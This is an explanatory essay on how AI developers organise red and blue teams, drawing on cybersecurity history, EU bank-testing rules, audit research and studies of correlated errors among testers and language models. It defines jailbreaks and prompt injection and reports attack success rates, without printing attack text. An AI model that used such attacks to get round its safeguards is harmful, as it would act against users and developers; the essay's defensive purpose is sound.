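# Red teams and blue teams in AI safety: whether to separate attackers from defenders

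## What red and blue teams are, and how cybersecurity divides them

A red team is a group of people, or sometimes a program, that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a real enemy does. A blue team builds, runs and repairs the system's defences. Computer security borrowed both names from military war games, and AI companies have since borrowed them from computer security. "Red teaming" now covers much of the testing these companies do on their models.

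The terms "red team" and "blue team" don't specify who should fill each role. The same engineers could attack and defend. A company could keep two teams, or pay outsiders to attack. It could also divide the work by professional background, with machine-learning researchers building the defences and security researchers trying to break them. Cybersecurity practitioners have had decades to think about separating attackers from defenders, and regulators have written some of the answers into law.

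### From war games to computer networks

The colours date from the Cold War, when American military simulations used red for the enemy and blue for the home side, according to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. One Pentagon war game of the 1960s, about the growing conflict in Vietnam, had a Red Team, a Blue Team and a supervising group called Control. The armed forces used red teams to challenge their own strategies and defences, according to a World Economic Forum account reported by WTOP (2026), a Washington news outlet. In 1984 the US Navy took the idea beyond simulations by setting up Red Cell, a unit that staged attacks on real naval installations.

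The best-known early exercise on computer networks is Eligible Receiver 97, which the US Defense Department ran in June 1997 under a programme of unannounced tests. A red team from the National Security Agency played hostile forces from North Korea, Iran and Cuba, according to the National Security Archive at George Washington University. SC Magazine, drawing on a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan, reported that the team got into the department's entire network in four days using only commercially available equipment and software. It reached the National Military Command Center on the first day. Many of the systems had very simple passwords or none. The National Security Archive credits the exercise with leading directly to the body that later became US Cyber Command.

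In a company today, red teamers use offensive hacking skills to try to get into a building or a network as a criminal or a foreign state would. The blue team is usually much larger and has other work to do. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), a set of rules for testing financial firms, lists typical blue-team tasks: running the security operations centre (the staff who watch a network for signs of intrusion), the IT infrastructure and the helpdesk, and handling day-to-day incidents.

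### Penetration tests and red-team exercises

People often use "red teaming" for any authorised attack, but security professionals distinguish several kinds of test. The simplest is a vulnerability scan, in which software looks for known flaws without exploiting them. A penetration test exploits the flaws to see how far an attacker could get and how much it would harm the business. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), which publishes security guidelines, warns that people often confuse the two.

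A red-team exercise extends the aims of a penetration test to the whole organisation, including its ability to defend itself, according to *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The attackers may deceive staff as well as probe machines, and they work in conditions closer to real life than to a laboratory. The European Commission similarly says that a penetration test often examines a single system in isolation, while a red-team test simulates a complete attack on a firm's people, processes and technology.

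A red-team exercise needs a blue team, because a large part of what it measures is whether the defenders notice the attack and how they respond. A penetration tester, by contrast, can list the flaws in a piece of software without any defenders taking part.

Both kinds of test need rules of engagement, an advance agreement on targets, limits, access and reporting. NIST calls for all parties to agree to these rules before a penetration test begins, partly because testers may come across legally protected information.

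### A worked case: how the EU tests its banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets out how financial firms must prepare for computer failures and attacks. Article 26 requires certain firms to undergo "threat-led penetration testing" at least every three years, on the live systems that support their critical functions. Authorities select the firms by importance and technical risk. By default, they include global systemically important banks, for example, and payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion of payments in each of the two previous years.

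Despite its name, the test is a red-team exercise. The Commission tells firms to pick testers who can run intelligence-led red-team tests "and not only penetration tests". The method comes from TIBER-EU, a framework the European Central Bank (ECB) first published in May 2018, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Guide* (2025). The current version, *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), follows DORA closely enough to serve as a handbook for it.

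A test begins with a notice from the authority. The firm appoints a control team, the few people who oversee the exercise, know both sides' plans and can stop it. Until the 2025 revision, the ECB called this group the White Team. Its members must be senior enough to have access to the management board, and the Commission wants as few of them as possible to limit the risk of leaks. They choose the testers, decide which of the firm's functions the test will cover and assess the risk of damage to the systems under attack, which customers are using at the time. A test manager from the authority follows every stage. The Commission strongly encourages authorities not to have test managers also supervise the firm during the test.

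Next, a threat intelligence provider from outside the firm studies who would plausibly attack the firm and what they could find out about it, which typically takes about four weeks. The provider then proposes scenarios, and the head of the control team selects at least three, of which at most one may rest on an imagined future threat. The testers turn the selected scenarios into a plan with "flags", the objectives inside the firm's systems that they will try to reach. Both the control team and the authority have to approve the plan.

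The attack lasts at least twelve weeks, and the blue team does not know about it. Not knowing about the test is part of the Commission's definition of a blue team. The test is kept secret because security staff who expect one are likely to be more alert than usual, which would make the firm look more secure than it is.

During these weeks the testers report to the control team at least weekly. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", meaning access or information that lets them move on to the next step. The ECB argues that this help is fair because a real attacker may have months to prepare and no legal or moral limits, while the testers have a deadline and a contract. In its experience, firms also gain more from a test when they give the testers more relevant information. The testers can receive this help and still be independent of the defenders.

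If the blue team detects the intruders, the control team keeps the alarm from escalating and looks for a way to continue the test in secret. As a last resort, and with the authority's consent, the test can continue as a limited purple-teaming exercise, in which attackers and defenders work through attacks and repairs together.

Once the attack phase is over, the head of the control team tells the blue team about the test. The testers have four weeks to deliver a report on the weaknesses they found, with root causes and recommended repairs. The blue team then writes its own report, which sets out its actions alongside the testers' and lists which of the testers' steps it detected. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the two teams replay the exercise together, going through what each of them did. Article 12 of the Commission's rules requires both this replay and a further purple-teaming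 exercise on topics the teams choose jointly. The ECB added the purple-teaming requirement to TIBER-EU in the 2025 revision.

The firm does not pass or fail the test, but it must draw up a remediation plan that gives the cause of each shortcoming, the planned repair and the staff responsible for it. The attackers recommend repairs, but the firm is responsible for making them. The European method therefore keeps the two sides strictly apart for about three months and then requires them to work together.

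### When insiders may attack

DORA allows some firms to use their own employees as the red team if the authority approves. The authority must first check that the firm has enough resources and has avoided conflicts of interest in designing and conducting the test. The threat intelligence must still come from outside the firm, and the firm must contract external testers every three tests. At the minimum pace of one test every three years, an outside team might therefore attack such a firm once every nine years.

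Banks that count as "significant" under the EU's supervision rules do not have this choice and may use only external testers, according to the EUR-Lex text. The rules are looser for the routine tests that DORA requires of all but the smallest financial firms. Those testers must be independent, but they may be internal or external.

Under the Commission's more detailed rules, a team that mixes insiders and outsiders counts as internal, so a firm cannot meet the requirement to use external testers in every third test by adding one consultant to its own team. An internal team needs a leader and at least two other members, all of whom must have worked for the firm or its group's IT provider for the previous twelve months. Staff who provide threat intelligence for a test may not do blue-team work for the same firm at the same time, and external testers may not work for a threat intelligence company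 that does such work.

The ECB is more reluctant than the legislators to accept internal testers. TIBER-EU allows them only in exceptional circumstances, and the firm must attest that none of them belongs to an incident team or would do blue-team work during an incident. The ECB worries mainly that insiders are so used to the firm's systems, people and processes that they may no longer see what a stranger would, and that they already know what the firm can detect, which a real attacker would have to discover. It adds that outsiders may have more resources and more up-to-date skills. When a firm does use its own people, the ECB recommends that at least an experienced external test manager join them.

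American guidance from NIST is looser. Control CA-8 in its catalogue calls for penetration tests, which insiders or outsiders may run. A risk assessment guides how independent the testers need to be. An enhancement, CA-8(1), specifies an independent tester or team, which NIST defines as one free from actual or apparent conflicts of interest over the development, operation or management of the target.

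In a companion passage, CA-2(1), NIST bars assessors from assessing their own work but lets them come from another part of the same organisation. The wording is not entirely consistent, because it also bars assessors from acting as employees of the organisations they serve. If an organisation is so small that the people who develop or run a system have to assess it themselves, NIST accepts their assessment if independent experts carefully review the results. NIST's main concern is thus that people do not test their own work. Whether the tester also needs a different employer depends on the stakes.

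### What changed when AI developers took over the words

In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a public contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where thousands of people signed up to attack eight large language models. The tasks included getting a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem and getting it to reveal a fake credit card number. The organisers called this red teaming, and CSET used the occasion to ask what the term now meant.

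The participants typed prompts rather than breaking into systems, and some experts thought this resembled stress-testing software more than red teaming in the security sense. It also did not cover theft of a model or tampering with the data that goes into it, and many AI systems do not take written prompts at all. Some companies had kept the broader meaning of red teaming. Google's account of its red team covered attempts to steal a model or plant a hidden trigger in it, and NVIDIA's covered the whole development process.

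While the typical method narrowed to prompting, the label spread to other kinds of testing. CSET (2025), reporting on a December 2024 workshop of people from universities, government and industry, found that people often use "red teaming" interchangeably with capability elicitation, which means testing what a system can do, whether or not there is a defender. Participants acknowledged that the field had no settled best practice. They generally agreed that AI red teaming involves adversarial methods, though some practitioners dispute even that. When a European bank says it has been through a TIBER-EU test, a reader can look up the minimum length of the attack, the experience the testers needed and what had to happen afterwards. A reader can't learn any of this from an AI developer's statement alone that it has "red-teamed" a model.

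CSET also warned against treating such a statement as a guarantee. A red team can prove that a model has a weakness but not that it has none, and its results apply only to one version of the model under particular conditions. Red teaming also measures security without improving it. CSET suggested that tests of a model's guardrails always include a version of the model without them, so that testers can see how much the guardrails contribute.

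If a red team only measures how secure a system is, someone else has to improve it, but the AI field often adopted red teams without blue teams. Both CSET pieces mention blue teams only when explaining where the terms came from. Their accounts of AI testing include testers, a model and its guardrails, but no defending team. AI developers also often announced a red team without naming a blue team.

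### What defence consists of for an AI model

The defensive work exists, whatever its name. For a large language model that the public can use, it has several parts:

- Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. The developer shows it examples or rewards it for refusing, so that this defence ends up inside the model.
- Input and output filters are separate programs, often smaller models, that check a request before the main model answers it or check the answer before the user sees it.
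- Monitoring means looking through the use of the model over time for patterns of abuse that a single message would not reveal.
- Account bans shut out users whom the developer has caught abusing the model.
- Repair after incidents starts when an attack has got through. Staff find out why, then retrain the model, adjust a filter or change the product around it.

These jobs call for different skills. Refusal training is machine-learning research, while an analyst who investigates suspicious accounts does work similar to that of a bank's security operations centre. A developer can therefore have a serious defence without a single group responsible for all of it.

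The European case for keeping tests secret from defenders also applies more to some AI defences than to others. A filter blocks the same messages whether or not its builders know that a test is under way, unless they have tuned it to the test beforehand. Monitoring, bans and incident repair depend more on people, who may well look harder when they expect an attack. A test that only sends prompts to a model, without involving the monitoring staff, covers only the automatic part of the defence.

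Two kinds of attack recur in this field. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes an input that gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, makes the model act against the wishes of its user, who is usually the victim.

How hard the attacker tries matters as much as the kind of attack. A static test runs through a fixed list of known attacks. It is easy to run and repeat, but a defender who has seen the list, or similar attacks, can prepare for it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the particular defence and designs an attack against it, as a determined enemy would. A filter that does very well on a static test can still do badly against an adaptive attack.

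Testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or target tasks on which an attack works. The two measures can give very different figures for the same defence. If an attack works on 5 per cent of attempts, attempts are independent, and an attacker may try each task 20 times, the chance of at least one success on a given task is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

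Repairing a model also differs from repairing a network. An administrator can often fix a software flaw with a specific patch, but further training can change a model's behaviour in ways nobody intended, and a stricter filter may start to block harmless requests. Developers therefore work in a break-fix cycle, in which a red team finds failures, defenders repair them, and the red team tests again, for as many rounds as time allows. The cycle requires regular contact between the two sides, whereas a TIBER-EU test postpones nearly all contact until the attack is over.

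### Three arrangements, and a separate question about professions

An organisation can divide attack and defence in three ways. The same people or team can do both, as when researchers build a filter and then try to get past it themselves. Attackers and defenders can also be separate teams in one company, with different managers. The internal testers that DORA permits fit this arrangement, since the ECB keeps them away from blue-team work. Finally, the attackers can work for a different organisation from the defenders, as the EU requires for its significant banks. Purple teaming is an activity rather than a fourth arrangement, since two teams with different employers can spend a week on it and then go back to their separate jobs.

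A split by profession gives attack and defence to people with different training, typically attack to security researchers and defence to machine-learning researchers. It determines what the attackers studied and what they are good at, and is independent of the arrangement that determines who manages and pays them.

Attackers and defenders can differ in profession, in employer, in both or in neither. A developer might hire security researchers as its red team and leave the defences to its machine-learning staff, which splits the work by profession inside one company. It might instead invite machine-learning researchers from a university to attack its model, so that attackers and defenders have different employers but much the same training. A single group can also include both professions, with everyone taking turns at attacking and defending.

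For the European bank tests, DORA and TIBER-EU set detailed rules about employers, conflicts of interest, and who may know what and when. They also require the leader of an external red team to have at least five years' experience in penetration and red-team testing, and at least two other members to have two years each. But the staff of a bank's security operations centre are security professionals too. Because the rules separate people who largely share a trade, they are a precedent for separating teams and employers, but not for assigning attack and defence to different professions.

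## Arguments for separating attackers from defenders, and for combining them

There are good arguments for keeping attackers and defenders apart, as the EU does during a bank test, and for having them work together, as it does afterwards. Some of the arguments for separation support only separate managers, while others support separate employers. Most of the arguments on both sides have serious counterarguments.

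### Why separate them

A team that has built a defence looks better if a test finds nothing wrong with it. If the same team also runs the test, it decides how hard to attack and when to stop, so it can get a clean result without lying, just by not trying very hard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to whole companies. A leading AI developer wants to release capable models quickly, but it also has to decide whether they are too risky to release, and its safety staff may come under pressure to narrow a test or sign it off early. The paper proposes that outside auditors check developers' safety claims, with red teaming as one of their methods. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI models from outside, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they also have an interest in the outcome.

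Moving the test outside the company does not remove the incentive problem. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants had to hire outside firms to measure their pollution, and each normally chose and paid its own auditor. When the researchers had other technicians repeat the measurements, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings turned out to have falsely put a plant within the legal limit. Auditors often charged less than the measurements would have cost, so they presumably skipped some.

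For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a flat fee from a central pool and had a sample of their readings checked. In the second year they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. Auditors of these plants were 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass, and the plants themselves polluted less. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement did not come from picking more honest people. The researchers tested the changes together, so they cannot say which mattered most, and measuring pollution is much simpler than attacking a language model. Still, an AI developer that picks and pays its own outside red team is in much the same position as the Gujarat plants that picked and paid their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor may worry about the next contract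 even if the fee does not depend on the findings, and they call for progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026.

Whatever their motives, people who test a defence they designed have blind spots. They mostly try the attacks they thought of when designing it, so they miss the same ones again. Micah Zenko, who interviewed more than 200 people for his book *Red Team* (2015), summed this up at the book's launch as "you can't grade your own homework" (Council on Foreign Relations, *Red Team* transcript). When an audience member suggested that a more diverse staff might solve the problem, Zenko replied that people who work together every day come to think alike. In an interview with The Parallax, *Why cybersecurity’s future may be in the hands of the devil’s advocate*, he also said that many people cannot conceive of harming their colleagues, even in a test.

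If Zenko is right about colleagues, a separate team in the same company only partly escapes the problem, because it shares the company's culture. But outsiders can have the same blind spots as the defenders, because they may have read the same papers and learned the same attacks. Researchers have run some experiments on whether a change of tester helps, by attacking published defences that their developers had already tested.

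Of the arguments for separation, only credibility clearly requires attackers and defenders to have different employers. Customers and regulators usually cannot see how a company tested its product, but they know it benefits from a good result, so they discount its report. They have less reason to discount the same report from someone with nothing to gain. Brundage and colleagues consider even a company's internal audit department too close, although such departments often have some independence from the product teams. People inside AI companies seem to accept the general point. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of staff at companies trying to build human-level AI, in which 98 per cent agreed that these companies should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models.

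But people can believe a report that is wrong, and the false readings in Gujarat came from third parties. An outsider's clean report is also only as reliable as the access the outsider had. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit. At the lowest, the auditors spend a few weeks on one system and take most of the company's statements on trust. Such an audit could not detect deliberate concealment, and they estimate, very roughly, that it would cost $300,000 to $600,000. Independence matters most when testers report that they found nothing. It matters much less when an attack succeeds, because the developer can run a working jailbreak and confirm the result, whoever found it.

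### Why combine them

Insiders know how a system works and why its builders designed it that way. They can also examine incident reports, the model's internals and versions without guardrails. They should therefore find more flaws in the same amount of time than an outsider who can only prompt the public product. Brundage and colleagues grant most of this. In their account, companies lack the credibility that outsiders often have, but outsiders often lack access, and most of their assessments still rely on public information and public products.

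A developer can fix much of that by giving outsiders more access, similar to how the control team in a European bank test gives stuck attackers a "leg-up". Brundage and colleagues want outsiders to have at least generous access for sending prompts to an AI model automatically. For stronger assurance, they suggest access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and permission to retrain it.

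Access does not replace years of familiarity, but insiders know less than they think. Zenko sat in on a planning exercise where police commanders and the organisers of the New York City Marathon worked through invented emergencies. Police who had protected the race for years learned there that the organisers had alternative finish lines.

Another argument for combining the two roles is speed. Whoever finds a flaw usually understands it best, and an attacker who sits with the defenders can explain it the same afternoon. An outside team may have to write a report and wait for someone to read it. A combined group should therefore complete more break-fix cycles before a release. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) emphasise this cycle in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. They want organisations to track, rank and repair each problem, then check that the repair has not caused a new one, and they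 argue that red teaming without these steps is a performance.

Majumdar and colleagues call for a dedicated blue team that works with the red team throughout the life of a system, but the two teams can remain separate.

Quick reports also achieve little if nobody has to act on them. Zenko gives the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) red team, which in the mid-1990s smuggled forbidden items past airport security with little difficulty. The team reported its results to its superiors. The FAA could send an airline a letter or impose a small fine, which arbitration then cut to almost nothing, and security hardly improved. Weak enforcement caused the delay, and moving the attackers closer to the screeners would not have changed that.

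The argument from secrecy holds that it is safest to keep testing in-house. Testers may need a model's weights or detailed security documents, and they end up with a list of attacks that work. Each additional organisation that holds this material is another place it could leak from. Brundage and colleagues take this concern seriously and add that an auditor who works for several competitors might carry information from one to another.

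Companies in other industries manage similar risks. Before a merger, for example, they let a small, walled-off team study confidential files in an isolated environment. Brundage and colleagues also describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used software that protects both sides' secrets during a test. So far, the software has been tried only on small systems that are not in commercial use.

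Keeping findings secret can also leave other companies unaware that their models have the same flaws. Majumdar and colleagues therefore recommend shared reporting channels, drawing on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) by Longpre and colleagues. A coordination centre would pass each report to everyone it concerns. Meta, for instance, could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model. Reports would follow a standard form, and testers who kept to agreed rules would have legal protection. A company could adopt this system and still do most of the attacking itself, but it would have to accept reports from outsiders and share some of its own reports.

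Another argument for combining the teams is that few people can attack an advanced model well. A company that separates attackers from defenders has to find more of these people or divide the ones it has between the two teams. Brundage and colleagues face this shortage in their own proposal, because many experts own shares in the companies they would audit, and barring all of them could leave too few auditors. They suggest that the lead auditor hold no direct stake, but that people who recently left a developer could still help with narrow technical tasks.

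The scarcity of skilled attackers may favour outside teams. An attacker employed by one developer tests only that developer's models, whereas an independent team can work for several and use what it learns on one job in the next, though this increases the risk to secrecy. Zenko (2025), in *Five Things Every Leader Should Know About Red Teaming*, offers a weaker reply to the problem of scarcity, claiming that nearly anyone can learn to red-team. He means challenging a company's strategy and explicitly excludes hacking, and the consultancy where he works sells this kind of exercise.

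The last argument for combining the teams is that separation affects which failures attackers look for. An attacker who never has to repair anything gains a reputation by breaking things. Striking or easy failures build that reputation better than dull ones that might do more harm, so defenders get a list that does not help them much. Majumdar and colleagues criticize this habit when they reject the hunt for clever "gotcha" flags. Feffer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reviewed six AI red-teaming exercises. Some testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and harder areas may have gone completely untested.

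These testers had little time and often vague goals, and subject experts with fewer limits explored the risks in more detail. The review did not compare attackers who repair with attackers who don't, so it cannot show that separation was at fault. Clearer rules of engagement might be enough to fix the problem, as when a European control team approves the objectives before an attack starts. Clients can also restrain showy attackers. Zenko met hackers who used crude methods because a client's security staff would otherwise dismiss the attack as too good to be realistic.

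### Outside and inside at once

The second of Zenko's six principles in *Red Team* is that a red team should be "Outside and Objective, While Inside and Aware". Cancian (2017), reviewing the book, explains this as avoiding groupthink while being sensitive to the organisation's concerns when presenting results. At the book's launch, Zenko described failures from too much separation and from too little. One Marine Corps red team sat in a separate building, and nobody listened to it. He said a team that is too much a part of the institution takes on its culture and starts carrying out the mission it should be questioning.

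This is hard to apply because Zenko offers no way to measure the right distance. It becomes easier if one considers a red team's independence separately from its knowledge. Independence depends on who pays the attackers, who can end their contract and who decides what they may attack. Their knowledge comes from the documents, access and explanations they get. A developer can give attackers a great deal of knowledge without taking away their independence.

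Majumdar and colleagues object to treating red teaming as "strictly an adversarial exercise" and see it as a joint search for actions or omissions by an organisation that could lead to real-world failures. They want policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the system's field of use to take part, since technical attackers are unlikely to notice every kind of harm. This joint approach works well for reviewing a design or repairing a flaw, but badly for testing whether the monitoring staff would notice an intruder, because that test fails if they have helped to plan it. Defenders can explain the system to the attackers before a test and go through the results with them afterwards, but they shouldn't have a say in the attack itself.

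### Two testers of an email assistant

The arguments from blind spots and from access pull in opposite directions, and a small calculation shows how they trade off. All its numbers are invented. Suppose a company has built an assistant that reads and answers email, and two testers look for flaws that a prompt injection could exploit. The first misses a share q1 of the flaws and the second a share q2. The correlation between their misses, r, is 0 if one tester's miss tells us nothing about the other's, and it rises towards 1 as they miss the same flaws. The share that both miss is then:

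q1q2 + r√(q1(1−q1)q2(1−q2))

The first term is the share of flaws both would miss if their errors were unrelated. The second adds the effect of shared blind spots. The company already has one insider, who misses 40 per cent of the flaws, and is deciding whom to add.

| Second tester | Misses alone | r | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another insider | 40% | 0.5 | 28% |
| Outsider with less access, unrelated errors | 60% | 0 | 24% |
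| Outsider with less access, slightly related errors | 60% | 0.2 | 28.8% |
| Outsider with better access, slightly related errors | 50% | 0.2 | 24.9% |

An outsider who is much worse than the second insider can still be the better choice if they catch more of the first insider's misses. With these numbers, that advantage disappears once r passes about 0.17. If the outsider's errors are completely unrelated to the insider's, the outsider can miss up to 70 per cent and still be the better choice. Choosing an outsider therefore helps only if their errors differ enough from the insider's and their access is not too poor. The last row shows that a company can make up for some overlap in errors by giving the outsider better access.

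Two insiders can miss many of the same flaws even if they never speak to each other. Suppose half the flaws are hard, and each insider has a 75 per cent chance of missing any one of them. The other half are easy, and the chance is 5 per cent. Each insider then misses 40 per cent of all flaws on average. Working separately, both miss 56 per cent of the hard flaws and almost none of the easy ones, or about 28 per cent of the total. If every flaw had the same 40 per cent chance of being missed, both would miss only 16 per cent.

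Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, proved the general result. Let a(i) and b(i) be the chances that methods A and B miss flaw i, and let E stand for the average over all flaws. If the two methods work independently on each flaw, the share that both miss is:

E[a·b] = E[a]·E[b] + Cov(a, b)

The covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive when the two methods tend to miss the same flaws, and it corresponds to the second term in the email example. If a team repeats method A, the covariance becomes the variance of a, which cannot be negative, so the returns from repeated testing diminish faster than they would if the tests were independent. Two different methods can have a negative covariance if each tends to catch the flaws the other misses, and the pair then does better than two testers with unrelated errors.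 A company looking for a second tester should therefore care more about how that person searches than about who employs them.

People who work for different employers can still make the same errors. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1985) reports an experiment on writing software rather than testing it. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. In one million tests, each version was very reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

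The problem may be worse when the testers are themselves language models, which some developers use as red teams. Using another company's model may not provide the independence expected of an outsider. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that errors become more similar as models become more capable.

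*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These figures are easier to compare with the email example, but they are only a rough guide because forecasting is not the same as finding flaws. If two AI testers each missed 40 per cent of the email assistant's flaws, with a correlation of 0.77 between their misses, both would miss about 34.5 per cent, so the second tester would add very little. The human range includes 0.17, the correlation at which the poorly informed outsider stops being more useful than a second insider.

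## Whether machine-learning teams should defend while security researchers attack

A second tester is most useful if they search differently from the first, and people with different training often do. This is one argument for having security researchers attack a model that machine-learning researchers have built and defended.

Another argument is that security researchers learn to look for the weakest part of a whole system. An attacker could break into an email assistant through the language model, the mail server, the login page or the code that connects them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of getting in by tricking the model and an independent 20 per cent chance of getting in through the other software. Trying both gives a 28 per cent chance of success. If the machine-learning team cuts the first chance to 1 per cent, the total only falls to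 about 21 per cent, but a red team that tested the model alone would report a tenfold improvement.

Security researchers also have long experience with testing. In its guidance *AI Red Teaming*, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, urges AI evaluators to build on more than four decades of software testing instead of reinventing it.

Machine-learning teams can defend a model by changing the model itself. A security researcher can report that a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but someone then has to assemble new training examples, retrain the model and check that it hasn't become worse at other tasks.

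The first argument against the split is that some attacks need machine-learning skill. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) lists several, including tampering with a model's training data and extracting private training data from a finished model. A security researcher who has never trained a model may not think of these attacks or be able to carry them out.

Retraining a model to remove a flaw can have side effects. It can also be expensive and may not be feasible, according to Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on a workshop of specialists from both fields. They expected developers to keep some models in service despite known flaws and try to limit the damage.

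In a test on coding tasks, prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time when the attacker had one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). If each attempt had independently had a 4.7 per cent chance, a hundred attempts would have succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time, so some targets evidently resisted repeated attacks. But a company cannot rely on a model that a persistent attacker can defeat on most targets.

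Security engineers are used to limiting the damage from flaws they cannot remove. As Sinha and colleagues note, nobody has a general fix for Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and the protocol that routes traffic across the internet is insecure but too entrenched to replace. Engineers block the attacks they know of, make others harder to carry out and add safeguards around the weak part. An AI model that will sometimes fail needs the same treatment, which a machine-learning team may have no experience providing.

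### What the two literatures cover

Sinha and several of the same colleagues also wrote a systematic review, *What Can GenAI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?* (2025), for the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. They compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cybersecurity red teaming. They found that all the AI papers mentioned a red team exploiting an AI component, but none of the cybersecurity papers did.

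The AI papers reported none of four stages of a conventional engagement: pre-engagement work, in which the two sides agree on aims and rules; scanning, which maps the target's systems; analysing which vulnerabilities are worth exploiting; and breaking into ordinary software. *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, a summary by the security vendor Adversa AI, adds that 93 of the 99 AI papers dealt only with direct prompt attacks and that eight reported responsible disclosure, which means telling the developer about a flaw before making it public.

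These counts describe what people publish, which may differ a lot from what they do. Commercial red teams work under contract and often cannot publish their findings. An academic who jailbreaks a public chatbot has no client, and so no pre-engagement meeting to describe. How the papers were sorted may also have affected the result, since a reviewer could reasonably classify a paper about a security team attacking an AI product as an AI paper. Google's red team, for example, already worked more broadly than the AI papers suggest.

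Even for papers, a count of zero doesn't show that the true share is zero. If the 69 cyber papers were a random sample, and about 4.2 per cent of all cyber papers mentioned an attack on AI, the sample would still include no such papers about one time in twenty (0.958⁶⁹ ≈ 0.05).

The review is better evidence of what newcomers would learn from each field's papers. By its figures, someone who read only the cyber papers would learn nothing about attacking a model, and someone who read only the AI papers would not learn how to plan an engagement or scan a network. This is a problem for the proposed split, which would give the job of attacking AI to the profession whose papers contained no examples of it.

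### Merging the two kinds of red team

Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red teaming should become a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. A security team could add people who understand models, or an AI team could add people who understand networks and software. The security field has absorbed new technologies this way before, including cloud services and internet-connected devices. Sinha and colleagues think extending its existing institutions would be easier, faster and cheaper than building new ones for AI.

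Each side would have to change how it works. Security teams would need to consult experts from other fields, such as psychologists on a chatbot's mental health effects or chemists on weapons, and protect their own testers from distressing material. When a flaw can't be patched, they would also need to report the whole class of weakness, because fixing one version of the attack leaves the others working. AI teams would have to specify which attackers they are imitating and what those attackers want. Sinha and colleagues complain that jailbreak researchers often pursue small gains in attack success rate without checking whether the attacker could find the same material through a web search.

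They also set out what a red team and its host, the organisation under test, owe each other:

| Matter | Host's duties | Red team's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of engagement | Define the scope, the likely attackers and the material needed for repairs | Advise from experience, then follow the rules and put the host's goals first |
| Legal protection | Protect testers who act in good faith | Act in good faith and stay within the agreed limits |
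| Disclosure | Set a policy and allow publication after a grace period | Report flaws according to the policy |
| Coordination with others affected | Settle who is responsible and keep the red team informed | Coordinate if responsible, and otherwise consider following up |

The duties in the last row might have helped when researchers found a way to extract training data from a model. They told OpenAI, which patched the flaw, but Google later released models with the same flaw.

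The red team demonstrates a flaw and argues that it matters, and the host works with the red team to repair it. None of these duties depends on anyone's profession, so Sinha and colleagues want machine-learning and security researchers to work together on the red team, while attackers and hosts remain distinct. Their proposal rules out a red team made up only of security researchers, but it allows the red team and host to be separate teams in one company or separate organisations.

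The opposing view is that AI differs in kind from other software and needs its own testers. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security*, an article from the security vendor TrojAI, argues that AI red teaming differs fundamentally from traditional security practice. In this account, cyber red teams and penetration testers examine networks, software and infrastructure, while AI red teams examine a model's behaviour, decisions and outputs. People who share this view have called for separate centres to handle reports of AI flaws and separate bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. They fear that security's existing rules would impose the wrong structure on a quickly changing field.

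Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest path and ignore the boundary between AI and other software. Components that are safe individually can be dangerous in combination, and a system with the right controls can be secure even if some of its parts are not. This is a good argument for testing the whole system. Their claim that the vulnerabilities of AI and of other software are not different in kind is less persuasive, because much of their own paper describes new risks, new ways of failing and flaws without known fixes. A joint red team could test the whole product even if a separate centre handled reports about models.

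Closer contact between the two professions has wider support than a merger. A workshop reported on by Musser and colleagues recommended closer collaboration, and Majumdar and colleagues blame the narrowness of AI red teaming partly on the lack of connection between the two communities.

### How much machine-learning skill attackers need

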